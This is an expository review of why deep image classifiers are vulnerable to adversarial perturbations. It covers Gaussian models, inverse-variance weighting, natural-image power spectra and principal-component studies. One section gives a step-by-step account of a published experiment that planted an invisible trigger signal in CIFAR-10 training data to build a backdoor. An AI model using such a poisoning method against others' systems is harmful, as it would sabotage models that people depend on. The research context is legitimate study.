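# Low-variance, high-frequency image directions and the adversarial vulnerability of deep networks

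## Why the best linear classifier relies on low-variance directions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A deep network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda can give a different label to a perturbed copy that looks the same to a person. Researchers have studied this effect for more than a decade and proposed many causes, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the mechanism.

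One proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability lies in the data rather than the network. Data vary much more in some directions than in others. Along a low-variance direction, even a slight difference between two classes reliably distinguishes them, so the most accurate classifier weights that direction heavily. A tiny change to the input along that direction is then enough to reverse the output. The argument takes only a few lines of algebra for a simple linear classifier, and it might extend to deep image classifiers because natural images vary least in their fine detail.

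### Distances, margins and two kinds of training

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern one can add to the image in any amount. The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation δ, written ‖δ‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Some work instead uses the max norm, the largest change to any pixel.

The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely a set of inputs spreads along every direction. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. By convention, they are ranked by variance (the square of the standard deviation along each direction), from largest to smallest. Along a low-variance direction, the inputs differ little from one another, whichever class they belong to.

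A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the products into a score wᵀx, and picks the class by the sign of the score. The margin of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, and equals |wᵀx| / ‖w‖. Small adversarial perturbations are therefore possible when |wᵀx| is much smaller than ‖w‖, a condition that the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w, so it mostly changes the coordinates with the largest weights.

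Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this geometry in an early explanation of adversarial vulnerability. If each of n pixels moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score falls by εmn. With enough pixels, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the score. Their logistic regression, a linear classifier, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s. When every pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it misclassified 99%.

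Standard training fits a classifier to be accurate only on unmodified inputs. Adversarial training perturbs the inputs at each step to raise the classifier's loss, the quantity that training is meant to lower, and then fits the classifier to the perturbed inputs. In an early trial on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut a network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, still counts the method among the most reliable defences.

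The argument from many small changes depends on the number of dimensions. It does not explain why a classifier should have large weights in some places and small ones in others. Explaining that requires a model of the data.

### Two Gaussian classes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives such a model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a Gaussian distribution N(yμ, Σ). The two classes are therefore clouds of the same shape, centred on μ and −μ, and Σ describes the spread within each cloud. Maximum-likelihood training selects the μ and Σ that make the observed data most probable, and with unlimited data it recovers the true values. The classifier then assigns a new input to the class under which that input is more probable, which is given by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

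The formula is easiest to read one principal component at a time. Let the class means lie at +μᵢ and −μᵢ along component i, and let the variance within each class be σᵢ². The logarithm of the ratio between the two class densities at the point xᵢ is then 2μᵢxᵢ/σᵢ². Adding up the components and dropping the constant 2 gives a linear score with weights

wᵢ = μᵢ / σᵢ².

The optimal rule divides each direction's class difference by the variance along that direction, which is called inverse-variance weighting. No classifier, linear or otherwise, makes fewer errors on data of this kind. Statisticians have long known the rule as Fisher's linear discriminant, and Ilyas and colleagues added a diagnosis of its adversarial vulnerability.

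Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The Mahalanobis distance √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which is derived from the data's covariance Σ, counts how many standard deviations a displacement δ covers. The adversary's limit is on the ℓ2 norm, which treats all directions alike. In a low-variance direction, a step that is short in the ℓ2 norm can be long in the Mahalanobis distance, and the classifier's score follows the Mahalanobis distance.

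They also prove a version of the claim for an adversary that is penalized at a rate C for the size of each perturbation. For a fixed total variance, this adversary does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction. In their formula, a direction with variance σ² adds (1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1 to the damage, which grows steeply as σ² falls towards 1/C. With C = 200, a direction with variance 0.01 adds 3 and one with variance 100 adds about 0.0001.

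In the theorem, "damage" means a rise in the likelihood loss, which measures how badly the perturbed data fit the Gaussian model. A rise in this loss need not mean more wrong decisions. The formula does not include the class difference μ, so a low-variance direction adds to the loss even if the two classes coincide along it. The classifier would give that direction a weight of zero, so no push along it could change a decision.

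Ilyas and colleagues find that robust training leaves the learned means unchanged and blends the learned covariance with the identity matrix, which shifts weight away from low-variance directions. Kumano gives a matching result for ℓ2-limited attacks, in which the weights that maximize accuracy under attack change from Σ⁻¹μ to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the size of the attack.

### A worked example

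In a simple example, two classes differ along two independent directions, L and H. Along L, the class means are +10 and −10, and the standard deviation within each class is 10. Along H, the means are +0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.1. The two directions are equally informative because each class mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint in both.

The optimal weights are 10/100 = 0.1 for L and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for H. The larger weight on H makes up for its smaller scale, so the two directions matter equally to the decision. Each adds 1 on average to the score of a positive input, with a standard deviation of 1. But an adversary who moves an input a fixed distance changes the score a hundred times as much along H as along L.

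| Classifier | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Accuracy after the worst perturbation of size 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and H, optimal weights | 92% | 0.2 | 50% |
| L alone | 84% | 10 | 84% |
| H alone | 84% | 0.1 | 16% |

The accuracies on unmodified data follow from the fact that the lowest possible error depends only on the Mahalanobis distance between the class means (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*). Half that distance is √2 standard deviations with both directions and 1 with L alone, which gives accuracies of 92.1% and 84.1%. The accuracies in the attack column follow from the weights. A perturbation of size 0.2 can lower the score by 0.2 × ‖w‖. For the optimal classifier this is about 2, which is the average score of a positive input, so the attack reduces the classifier to guessing. For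 the classifier that uses L alone, the score falls by 0.02 from an average of 1, and accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.6%. The perturbation is about a hundredth of the distance between the class means, which is about 20.

Accuracy alone does not reveal this. If H had a mean shift of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, like L, the best classifier would still score 92%, but its boundary would lie 14 units from each class mean instead of 0.2. Dan and colleagues give another pair of problems with the same accuracy but different robustness, using equal variance in every direction and an attack limited in max norm. When the class difference is spread thinly over all coordinates, no classifier does better than chance under attack, but when the whole difference is in one coordinate, a nearly perfect robust classifier exists.

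Low variance within each class is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable either. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 and class means at +10 and −10 would get a weight of 1,000, but the boundary would lie 10 units from each mean. H creates vulnerability because its class means are very close together. The classifier can still use this small difference because the spread around each mean is similarly small.

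Giving up H lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points in this example, but robustness does not always reduce accuracy. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers on data with several blocks of directions, each with its own variance and its own importance for the label. They found that some directions can be defended without any loss of accuracy, though a trade-off remains for others.

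It is questionable to call the flipped decisions errors. Under the model's own probabilities, an input at the mean of the positive class has odds of about 55 to 1 of being positive. Moving it by 0.2 along H makes the odds even, so a score of zero is correct for the new point. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) formally define an attack as consistent if it changes the classifier's decision but leaves the true label probabilities unchanged, and inconsistent if it changes those too. By this definition, every attack that flips the optimal Gaussian classifier's decision is inconsistent, because the classifier's score and the true score rise and fall together.

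One response is to measure the size of a perturbation differently. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) recommends the Mahalanobis distance for data whose features differ in scale. This reverses the ranking in the example, because the optimal classifier's boundary lies 1.4 standard deviations from each class mean, while the boundary of the classifier that uses L alone lies only 1 away. For photographs, however, people decide which changes count as small, and they still see a panda in the perturbed image, whatever the pixel statistics imply. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and therefore conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon.

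### Non-robust features

Direction H is an instance of what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. It is ρ-useful if its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. It is γ-robustly useful if the agreement is still at least γ after an adversary has applied the worst allowed perturbation to every input:

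E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A non-robust feature is useful in the first sense but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Such a feature predicts the class on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Standard training does not penalize these features, because its loss depends only on how well they predict the class.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) applies the definition to linear features. If f measures position along a single direction, its usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε/s, where ε is the ℓ2 limit on the perturbation and s is the standard deviation of the whole dataset, over both classes, along that direction. Here s is 14.1 for L and 0.141 for H, and both features have an ordinary usefulness of 0.71. With ε at 0.2, L keeps a usefulness of 0.69, while H drops to −0.71 and so predicts the wrong class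 as strongly as it predicted the right one without the attack. H is robust only when ε is below 0.1, and L only when it is below 10.

Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a low-variance direction unrelated to the class produces a feature that still predicts the label, but that an adversary can reverse by changing the low-variance part. The mixture meets the definition even though neither part does on its own. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the definition allows such mixtures, but not that the mixtures explain their experimental results. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, gave it that wrong label, and trained a new network on the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network reached 43.7% accuracy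 on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, whereas mixtures of Goh's kind would have taught it the wrong associations.

### From the model to images

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that photographs contain fragile clues that generalise, but it does not show whether those clues lie in low-variance directions, as they do in the Gaussian model, or somewhere else. Each clue can be weak on its own. A hundred independent directions, each with a class difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, together carry as much information as H does alone. Goh saw a similar pattern in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, where the less robust components were also less useful, but a combination of many of them was both useful and non-robust.

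Training may also fail to find the optimal weights. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most network training. High-variance directions limit the step size, so the weights on low-variance directions settle slowly. With variances as far apart as those of L and H, the weight on H would need roughly 10,000 times as many steps as the weight on L. Contrary to what the Gaussian model suggests, Haldar and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable classifier is the one that stopped training too early. In their data the classes do not overlap at all along the low-variance directions, so a fully trained classifier has a wide margin. A small weight on low-variance directions therefore does not guarantee robustness.

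Deep networks may also have weaknesses that linear models lack. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn the classes. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause. Gorton and Lewis point to superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions. This account may be compatible with the one based on non-robust features, because *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training drops the non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack.

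Given its assumptions, the Gaussian model is hard to fault. How well it explains adversarial vulnerability depends on whether classes of real images differ slightly but reliably in the directions where the images vary least. It also depends on whether deep networks, which are neither linear nor fully optimised, learn to rely on those differences.

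## A linear classifier applied to the spectrum of natural images

Applying the Gaussian model to photographs requires knowing which directions in pixel space have low variance. Vision scientists found in the 1980s that photographs differ greatly in their broad areas of light and dark but very little in their fine detail, and that the variance falls in a regular way as the detail gets finer.

### Splitting an image into waves

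The spatial frequency of a striped pattern is the number of times it repeats across the image. A pattern of frequency 1 makes one side of the image lighter and the other darker, while a pattern of frequency 16 consists of narrow stripes. In an image 32 pixels wide, 16 is the highest frequency along a row, because every cycle must contain at least one light pixel and one dark one.

The Fourier basis consists of smooth waves at every frequency and orientation that fits the pixel grid. Any image is a sum of these waves, each with its own strength and phase (the position of its crests). The waves are perpendicular directions in pixel space, so describing an image by its waves instead of its pixels only rotates the axes, which leaves lengths unchanged. A perturbation therefore has the same ℓ2 norm in either description, and an adversary with a limit on that norm can build a perturbation of the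 maximum size from coarse waves, fine waves or any mixture.

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) basis is a similar set of waves built from cosines alone. It gives one real number per wave, whereas the Fourier transform gives complex numbers that combine strength and phase. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) chose the DCT for their measurements on deep networks, noting that it avoids complex numbers and is close to the principal component basis, in which the coordinates of an image are uncorrelated.

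### How fast the power falls

The power spectrum is the average squared amplitude of images at each spatial frequency f. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured it for six photographs of outdoor scenes without buildings or roads, taken in England and Greece. He digitised them at 256 by 256 pixels and corrected for the blur of the camera and film, which weakens fine detail. In all six, the amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, so the power fell roughly as 1/f².

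Field also gave a reason to expect this, which assumes that the statistics of a scene do not depend on the viewer's distance. Doubling the distance doubles the spatial frequency of every pattern, so the total power between frequencies f and 2f, a range called an octave, must be the same for every f. The number of waves in an octave grows as f², so the power of each wave must fall as 1/f². An octave of fine detail therefore has as much variance as an octave of broad shapes, but the number of directions sharing that variance quadruples with each higher octave.

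Six photographs are too few to establish the exponent, and Field did not claim that they were typical. He named a field of grass and the night sky as exceptions, and the power per octave varied between his photographs. Later measurements on larger collections also found an average exponent close to 2. Torralba and Oliva worked on classifying scenes by their power spectra in 1999, and their *Statistics of Natural Image Categories* (2003) examined how image statistics differ between kinds of scene. The spectrum therefore depends partly on the class, which complicates the Gaussian model because that model assumes both classes have the same covariance.

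### Why the waves are nearly principal components

A power spectrum gives the variance along each wave, but the waves are principal components only if they are also uncorrelated with one another. They are uncorrelated under an assumption called stationarity, which means that the statistics of the images do not depend on position. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and under stationarity this tendency is equally strong everywhere in the image.

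The covariance between two pixels then depends only on the displacement d between them, and one can write it as c(d). For a single row of N pixels, multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave of frequency k gives

Σ_y c(x − y) e^(2πiky/N) = [ Σ_d c(d) e^(−2πikd/N) ] · e^(2πikx/N).

The bracket does not contain the position x, so the matrix multiplies the wave by a number, which makes the wave an eigenvector. That number is the variance along the wave, and at every nonzero frequency it equals the power at that frequency. The same calculation works in two dimensions.

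The result is exact only if the row wraps around, with its last pixel next to its first. Real photographs have edges and are not quite stationary, since the sky is usually at the top. Even so, principal component analysis of small patches of photographs gives patterns that closely resemble Fourier waves.

Because power falls as 1/f², the low-variance directions are those of fine detail. A wave of frequency 16 has 1/256 of the variance of a wave of frequency 1, and 1/16 of its standard deviation. The directions L and H in the worked example, whose variances differ by a factor of 10,000, would correspond to waves of frequency 1 and 100.

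### When fine detail gets a large weight

Low variance does not guarantee a large weight, because the optimal weight also depends on the difference between the class means, and the power spectrum gives no information about that difference. The condition below is an original, unpublished derivation from the Gaussian formula for the weights, assuming that the variance and the difference between the class means both follow power laws.

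Let the variance within each class fall as f⁻ᵃ and the difference between the class means as f⁻ᵇ. The optimal weight divides the second by the first:

weight ∝ f^(a−b).

The signal-to-noise ratio of a single wave, which measures how well that wave alone separates the classes, divides the mean difference by the standard deviation:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ f^(a/2−b).

Weights therefore grow with frequency whenever b is smaller than a. For natural images, a = 2, and three choices of b give very different classifiers for a 32-pixel image.

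| b | Weight at frequency 16, relative to frequency 1 | Signal-to-noise ratio at frequency 16, relative to frequency 1 | Standard deviation of the images along w, relative to frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.60 |

The last column gives a measure of vulnerability calculated from the weights. In the Gaussian model, the distance from a class mean to the boundary is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the midpoint between the classes, multiplied by the standard deviation of the data along the weight vector w. The Mahalanobis distance determines the accuracy. If two classifiers are equally accurate, the one with the smaller standard deviation along w is therefore easier to fool, because its boundary is closer to the class means in the same proportion. The column is calculated for frequencies from 1 to 16, with the number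 of waves at each frequency proportional to f, as in a two-dimensional image.

At b = 1.5 the boundary is about a sixth as far away as it is at b = 3, for the same accuracy and the same spectrum. The gap widens in larger images, which have room for finer waves. In an image 224 pixels wide, where the frequencies run up to 112, the standard deviation along w is 0.015 at b = 1.5 and 0.48 at b = 3. The classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on both a steep spectrum and a class difference that fades slowly enough as the detail gets finer. With a shallower spectrum (a = 1), even b = 1.5 would give fine waves smaller weights than coarse ones.

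A classifier can get most of its accuracy from fine detail, even though no single high-frequency wave is of much use, because there are so many of these waves. At b = 1.5, doubling the frequency halves a wave's squared signal-to-noise ratio, but each octave has four times as many waves as the one below it. Squared ratios of independent directions add up, so the total doubles with each octave. At b = 3, the total instead falls to a quarter with each octave.

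An earlier attempt to link the spectrum to adversarial examples relied on high-dimensional geometry rather than class differences. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, started from the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If the images that a network assigns to a class filled such a ball evenly, almost all of them would be near the boundary. Dube used the 1/f² law only to bound how fast the ball grows with resolution. Real images do not fill a region of pixel space evenly, so we can infer little about typical photographs from this result.

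Dube also disputed the claim that linear classifiers are vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many small changes add up when an input has many pixels, and Dube objected that the score those changes must overcome also grows with the number of pixels. The objection is fair in that the number of pixels alone does not determine vulnerability. But Dube's theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples follows only from the fact that some points in an unbounded space lie far from any boundary. Vulnerability depends on where the data lie, and in the Gaussian model they can be very close to the boundary.

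### Trucks and frogs

Measuring b for a real dataset requires comparing the classes along each direction separately. Goh did something close to this with the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using their singular vectors, or principal components, as the directions. He plotted each vector's correlation with the label (its usefulness) against the standard deviation of the data along it (its robustness). High-frequency components scored lower on both.

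In the derivation, usefulness falls with frequency when b is greater than a/2, which is 1 if a = 2. The case b = 1, where every wave is equally informative, does not fit these two classes. Goh's trend is compatible with both b = 1.5 and b = 3, which have opposite effects on the weights. The plot shows no component that is both useful and fragile in the way H is.

Goh built the useful, non-robust combination by discarding every component above a robustness threshold and adding up the rest, each with a plus or minus sign chosen to make it agree with the label. A value of b = 1.5 would produce such a combination, because the fine detail would then contain many weak clues that become a strong one when a classifier combines them.

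Chance could produce some of the same effect. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of trucks and frogs, so a direction unrelated to the label will typically have a correlation with it of about 0.01, positive or negative. If 2,000 such directions were rescaled to equal variance, signed to correlate positively with the label, and added together, the sum would have a correlation of about 0.36 with the label on those same images and about zero on new ones. The effect would be smaller in Goh's case because Goh did not rescale the components. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is safer evidence because they tested their networks on new images, though they did not sort the clues by frequency.

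### Where photographs depart from the model

Stationarity makes the waves principal components, but if it held within each class, a linear classifier would have almost nothing to work with. Every position would have the same average brightness, so the mean image of each class would be a uniform patch, and the class means could differ only at frequency zero. In real datasets, the class means also differ at other frequencies because photographers centre their subjects and keep the sky at the top. But a tree's leaves are in a different place in every photograph, so averaging many photographs blurs them away, which raises b for differences between mean images.

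A nonlinear classifier can do better by using differences in variance. Suppose one class has 10% more variance than the other at every frequency, as a rougher texture might. If both classes are Gaussian, the optimal classifier compares the squared strength of each wave with its expected value under each class. A small change in a wave shifts the score in proportion to the wave's strength divided by its variance, which is typically about one over the standard deviation. With a = 2, the classifier is 16 times as sensitive at frequency 16 as at frequency 1. Inverse-variance weighting thus appears even when the class means are equal. This is one reason to think deep networks might behave like the linear model even where the means give that model little information.

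Images are also not Gaussian. The classical spectral model treats the Fourier coefficients as independent Gaussian variables whose variance falls with frequency. *The local low-dimensionality* (2014) contrasts this model with measurements from filters tuned to one orientation and a band of frequencies. The filters' responses are heavy-tailed, with most close to zero and a few very large. Field had found a related pattern in his six photographs, where a small share of the responses from filters about one octave wide accounted for a large share of the variance.

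The Gaussian result holds only in part when the distributions have heavy tails. For any two classes with the same covariance, the weights Σ⁻¹μ still give the largest separation between the class means relative to the spread of the scores. But they are no longer guaranteed to give the fewest errors, and a nonlinear classifier may make fewer.

Uncorrelated waves can still depend on each other. A sharp edge contains waves of many frequencies whose crests line up, so its coarse and fine parts occur together. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports evidence of such a link in trained networks. A classifier for which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on a test set in which only robust features were useful. The paper concludes that both kinds of feature rely on the same underlying patterns. If so, the worked example is too simple for photographs, because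 it treats L and H as separate sources of information. The fragile clue may be the fine-grained part of a pattern whose coarse part people can see.

The optimal weights depend on the covariance within each class, Σ, while power spectra and principal components usually come from the pooled covariance of the whole dataset. This difference does not affect the classifier when the two classes are equally common and have means at μ and −μ. The pooled covariance is then Σ + μμᵀ, and using its inverse in place of Σ⁻¹ changes only the length of the weight vector, not its direction.

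Along any direction, the pooled variance equals the within-class variance plus the squared distance from each class mean to the midpoint. If the pooled variance is small, the class means must be close together along that direction, so any classifier that uses it alone is easy to fool. Low within-class variance does not guarantee this. With ten or a thousand classes that have different covariances, the pooled spectrum is only a rough guide to the classifier's weights.

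### Six predictions for deep networks

No formula gives the weights of a deep network, so the case for extending the linear model to deep networks has to rest on experiments. Ilyas and colleagues gave one reason to look to the data. They altered the CIFAR-10 training images so that the only useful features were, as nearly as possible, those that an adversarially trained network used. They made each new image by starting from an unrelated one and adjusting it until the adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original.

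Standard training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images. The choice of features in the data can therefore make a network robust without any change to the training method. The experiment does not show whether the features they removed lay in low-variance directions.

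If deep networks weight their inputs as the optimal Gaussian classifier does, and if class differences fade slowly enough with frequency, six predictions follow.

1. Adversarial perturbations fall mainly in low-variance directions. The shortest path to a linear boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so perturbations should contain far more fine detail, relative to coarse detail, than photographs do.

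2. Low-variance directions predict the class. A classifier that sees nothing else should do better than chance on new images. If it cannot, the optimal weights there are zero and the explanation fails.

3. Moving the data's spectrum moves the weakness. If someone rebuilt a dataset so that its broad shapes varied least, networks trained on it should become most sensitive to changes in broad shapes. A weakness that stayed in the fine detail would have to come from the network.

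4. Architecture matters little. The optimal weights depend only on the means and covariance of the data, so networks of different designs should share their weak directions. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar reason for the fact that perturbations computed for one network often fool another.

5. The optimal classifier is itself vulnerable. In the Gaussian model, no classifier makes fewer errors than the one that small perturbations can defeat. On images for which the best possible classifier is known, small perturbations should change its decisions too.

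6. Training against small perturbations shifts reliance to high-variance directions. Kumano's formula for the linear case adds a constant τ to every variance before dividing, which matters most where the variance is small. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and τ equal to the variance at frequency 4, the weight at frequency 16 drops from 4 times the weight at frequency 1 to a quarter of it.

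## Class signals planted in low-variance principal components

The first prediction is that adversarial perturbations fall mainly in low-variance directions. Researchers can test this directly using principal components, which are directions ranked by their measured variance. Some have deliberately built networks that misclassify images after small changes along low-variance components. Others have measured which directions adversarial perturbations lie in for ordinary networks.

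### Tilting the boundary

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) gave an early version of the low-variance explanation. They assumed that images occupy only a thin region of pixel space. A decision boundary has to separate the classes inside that region, but its angle outside the region makes almost no difference to accuracy. If the boundary tilts until it lies nearly flat against the data, every image is close to it, and a short step out of the region crosses it.

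For a linear classifier, tilting means turning the weight vector towards a low-variance direction z. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance v_z along z and v along the direction that the classifier used before. Turning the weight vector from an angle θ₁ to a larger angle θ₂ then changes the classification of a fraction

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan θ₁) ]

of the inputs. In Tanay and Griffin's example, v is 1, v_z is one millionth, and the weight vector turns from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the inputs change class, but a typical input ends up about six times closer to the boundary. By the same formula, a tilt that brings the boundary a hundred times closer reclassifies about 3%.

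Unlike inverse-variance weighting, this argument does not require the direction z to contain any information about the class. In the worked example, H received a large weight because it improved accuracy. The tilting formula shows only that a classifier can rely on a low-variance direction with little loss of accuracy. It does not explain why training would produce such a classifier. Tanay and Griffin attributed this to overfitting, in which a classifier fits chance patterns in its training set that do not recur in new data.

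Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers fitted to have a wide margin. They made artificial images in which one half was random noise and the other half was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the classifier ignored the noise images and stayed robust. Without it, the classifier fitted all of them by tilting 87° away from the difference between the class means, and barely visible, fine-grained perturbations could fool it.

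The same thing happened with the 3s and 7s of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tanay and Griffin trained classifiers at seven strengths of regularisation, and the tilt grew from 4° at the strongest to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. In the most accurate classifier, the weight on each group of components was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data along those components. Only the overfitted classifiers relied mostly on low-variance components.

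This looks like the reverse of inverse-variance weighting, but it does not test the formula directly. Tanay and Griffin sorted only the part of the weight vector perpendicular to the difference between the class means, and the penalty itself discourages large weights. When they rescaled all components to equal variance before training, the penalty no longer limited the classifier's use of the low-variance ones. Test error fell slightly, to 1.5%, and perturbations of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could change the predicted class. The components responsible should have had no variance, but rounding errors gave them some.

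*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) also tested linear classifiers, and did find the pattern that inverse-variance weighting predicts. Many of the components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance rose, except on the first component. Removing the low-variance components made the classifier considerably more robust and only slightly less accurate, which suggests that those components contained a little information about the class.

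Tanay and Griffin suspected that overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable too. Their account and the Gaussian model agree on where perturbations should fall but differ on the remedy. Better regularisation should make networks robust without any loss of accuracy if overfitting is the cause, but if the low-variance directions are informative, giving them up reduces accuracy even with unlimited training data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* points out that Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only the linear case, so the extension to deep networks was a hypothesis.

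### Building vulnerable networks on purpose

In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) asked whether someone could make a robust classifier vulnerable without changing its performance on ordinary images. For MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they edited the networks' weights after training. They planted a signal in the training data only for CIFAR-10.

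The simplest construction added a multiple k of the last principal component to the weight vector of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s. The error rate stayed at 2.0% for every k tried up to 100, but as k grew, smaller perturbations along that component were enough to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7. Another construction altered a multilayer network so that the top-left pixel, which is always black in MNIST, fed directly into the score for the digit 0. The network still classified ordinary digits as before, but a faint change to that pixel could make it classify any digit as 0.

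No pixel in SVHN is always black, so the attack there used components with small but nonzero variance. The network had four fully connected layers, the first of which turned 3,072 pixel values into 512 features. Tanay and colleagues rewrote this layer in terms of the principal components of the images and of the features, then connected the 32 lowest-variance image components to the 32 highest-variance feature components. A step of size ε along the lowest-variance image component moved the highest-variance feature component by 40ε. Ordinary images vary so little along these image components that accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median length of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

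The CIFAR-10 experiment used a modern convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Editing its weights by hand was difficult because the filters in the early layers have too few inputs to tilt in many directions. Tanay and colleagues therefore trained the weakness into it, in five steps:

1. They took a photograph of an apple from another dataset, CIFAR-100, and kept only the part that lies in the principal components holding the last 0.5% of CIFAR-10's variance. This part was the signal.
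2. They set its strength at three times the 99th percentile of what ordinary training images contain along the same direction, which was still too faint to see.
3. They added the signal to half of the training images and assigned those images to a target class that was always wrong.
4. They trained a network on the mixture, with the signal ten times stronger at first and fading to its final strength over the first 50 of 200 passes through the data.
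5. They repeated the procedure with four other apples, and then with the signal in 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the images.

The five networks trained on the half-and-half mixture reached 94.9% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 95.2% for a network trained normally. Adding the invisible signal to test images made the networks misclassify them. The attack still worked when only one training image in a thousand contained the signal, and weakened substantially only at one in ten thousand.

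Tanay and colleagues conclude that low-variance components are a sufficient condition for adversarial vulnerability. This is true in that anyone who can edit a network's weights or training data can use such components to make it vulnerable. But the experiment does not show that ordinary training also makes networks vulnerable through these components. The same signals did not fool the normally trained network, even though the data varied just as little along those components. The optimal Gaussian classifier would not use the components either if the classes did not differ along them.

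The planted signal was also a much better clue to an image's class than natural images are likely to contain. If ordinary images are roughly Gaussian along its direction, the signal shifts an image by nearly eight standard deviations, whereas the two class means along H are two standard deviations apart. The signal started out ten times stronger, which helped the network find it. Weak natural clues scattered over many components might be harder to learn.

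### The dispute over the last components

An early study of ordinary networks seemed to confirm that perturbations favour low-variance components. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) split each image into principal components and whitened the coefficients, dividing each by the standard deviation of the data along its component so that all components have the same variance on ordinary images. They measured how widely an image's coefficients spread over the last components (the 2,500th to the 3,072nd for CIFAR-10).

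The spread was usually larger for adversarial images. With an attack that takes many small steps, a random adversarial image had a larger spread than a random clean one 92.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 92.4% on Tiny-ImageNet and 100% on MNIST. With a cruder attack that changes all pixels in a single step, the figure was 100% on all three datasets.

In one suspiciously strong MNIST result, every image from the single-step attack was more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average spread of clean images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the effect to the image border. MNIST digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last principal components consist mostly of those pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Any attack that leaves a trace of grey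 on the border therefore stands out, whether or not that trace helps fool the network.

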